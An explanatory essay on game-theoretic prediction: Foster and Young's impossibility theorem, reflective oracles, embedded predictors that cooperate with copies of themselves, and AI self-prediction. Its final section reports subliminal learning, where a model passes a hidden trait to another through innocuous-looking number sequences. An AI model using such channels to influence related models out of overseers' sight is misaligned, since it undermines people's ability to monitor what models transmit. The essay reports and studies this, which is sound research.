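Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumptions about which strategies the players consider. They start with a game like matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both to randomize over all their moves. Then they change each payoff by a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range. Each player knows only their own payoffs, learns only from the moves they see, and always takes the better option, however slight the advantage. Foster and Young prove that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, however the players learn.

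The proof relies on such players randomizing only when two options have exactly equal expected payoffs. Suppose Ann gets 1.1 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. If she expects Ben to play heads with a probability of 0.476, heads is worth 0.5236 to her and tails 0.524, so she plays tails for certain. If Ben predicts that, he plays heads for certain, and her forecast is wrong. Only a forecast of exactly 10/21 would make her indifferent. She could have formed only finitely many forecasts by any given round, so the chance that a randomly drawn payoff would make her indifferent under one of them is zero.

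The theorem doesn't cover people who would toss a coin over a difference of 0.0004, because they aren't rational in this strict sense. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regularities. If each player replies to the other's average past behaviour, the long-run shares of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

### An oracle that can toss a coin

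Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to find a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. This imaginary device answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with a probability above 1/2?" Programs can consult the oracle, so it has to answer questions about programs whose output depends on its answers.

A contrarian program could query a reflective oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But the oracle can answer at random when the true probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the random answer is allowed. Randomizing also solves the equation that had no solution in matching pennies.

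The set of strategies that a program could follow with the help of one such oracle includes every computable strategy, as well as best replies to beliefs about the set itself. Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper didn't fully prove that this set meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and they supply the missing proof. If players know the game, spread their beliefs over the whole set and choose best replies, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

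This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems. The set isn't neutral in Nachbar's sense, because some of its random strategies have no deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's argument depends on payoffs that can be any real number, which this theory doesn't allow. The oracle can also shift the players' forecasts enough to make two options exactly equal.

If players don't know what game they are in, even a grain of truth may not be enough. Leike and colleagues describe one player who repeats heads, heads, tails while the other, who wins when the coins differ, always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and would win two thirds by always playing tails. But each player starts out nearly certain that they would get nothing ever again if they changed their play, so neither tries it. They can avoid this with Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random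 according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. The chance that each player's strategy is close to a best reply then approaches 100%.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Programs can approximate some of these oracles ever more closely, but no one can know how close the current answer is. The players must also all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

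### Predictors that are part of the world they predict

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Such an agent can use what it does as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against another agent, with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
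|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

If the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability s, it expects a payoff of 3s from cooperating and s + 4(1 − s) from defecting. Cooperating looks better whenever s is above 2/3, and for an exact copy s is 1. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, but their objection doesn't undermine the prediction that the copy will choose the same way.

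From the start, the agents' beliefs also favour universes in which the agents are similar, because shorter descriptions get more weight. If one agent takes a million bits to describe, two copies take only slightly more, while two unrelated agents take about two million.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself, its predictions become accurate. The agents then approach a state in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Ensuring that they settle into an equilibrium based on their true similarities requires further conditions. They also prove that a predictor exists that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use it. No one could run this ideal predictor, but its existence shows that mutual prediction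 needn't lead to contradiction, even when the candidates include every computable universe.

### Do AI systems know one another better than we do?

Meulemans and colleagues cite AI systems built from the same base model as an example of agents that are similar because of their common origin. Such systems can influence each other in ways that people would miss. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the second model sometimes picked up the obsession, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

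The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small open model. It usually didn't appear when the two models were built on different base models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. This explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

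The second model came to like cats, but nothing suggests that it knew the first one did, so this is evidence of influence rather than knowledge. To test for knowledge, researchers could show a model sequences of numbers from ten teachers, each with a different favorite animal, and ask it to name each teacher's favorite. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. If a related model scored 60% while people and unrelated models scored 10%, that would show that related models can get information from the numbers that others can't.

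Studies of self-prediction test knowledge more directly. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model's predictions were more accurate. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues report that without such training, most models' predictions about themselves matched their own behaviour no better than they matched other models' behaviour. Only GPT-4o beat always predicting the most common answer, and only barely.

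Even the success with training has another explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and have no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity explains. A model could therefore predict its own answer by working out what it would say, without observing how it works. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets up a test to distinguish this kind of inference from self-observation. A model writes a sentence with its randomness set low or high, then reports which setting it had. The researchers compare its accuracy with that of the same model, and of other models, when given only the prompt and the sentence. If the writer is no more accurate than the readers, its report adds no information beyond what the text reveals.

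If similarity is what makes prediction easier, it should also help a language model predict closely related models. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a model that used its own answer to predict another's would often be right, even when the other model's answer was wrong. A person who doesn't share those mistakes can't do this unaided, but can ask one model the question and use its answer to predict the other's. People can therefore get much of whatever advantage AI systems have in predicting related models, provided the model they ask answers as it normally would.
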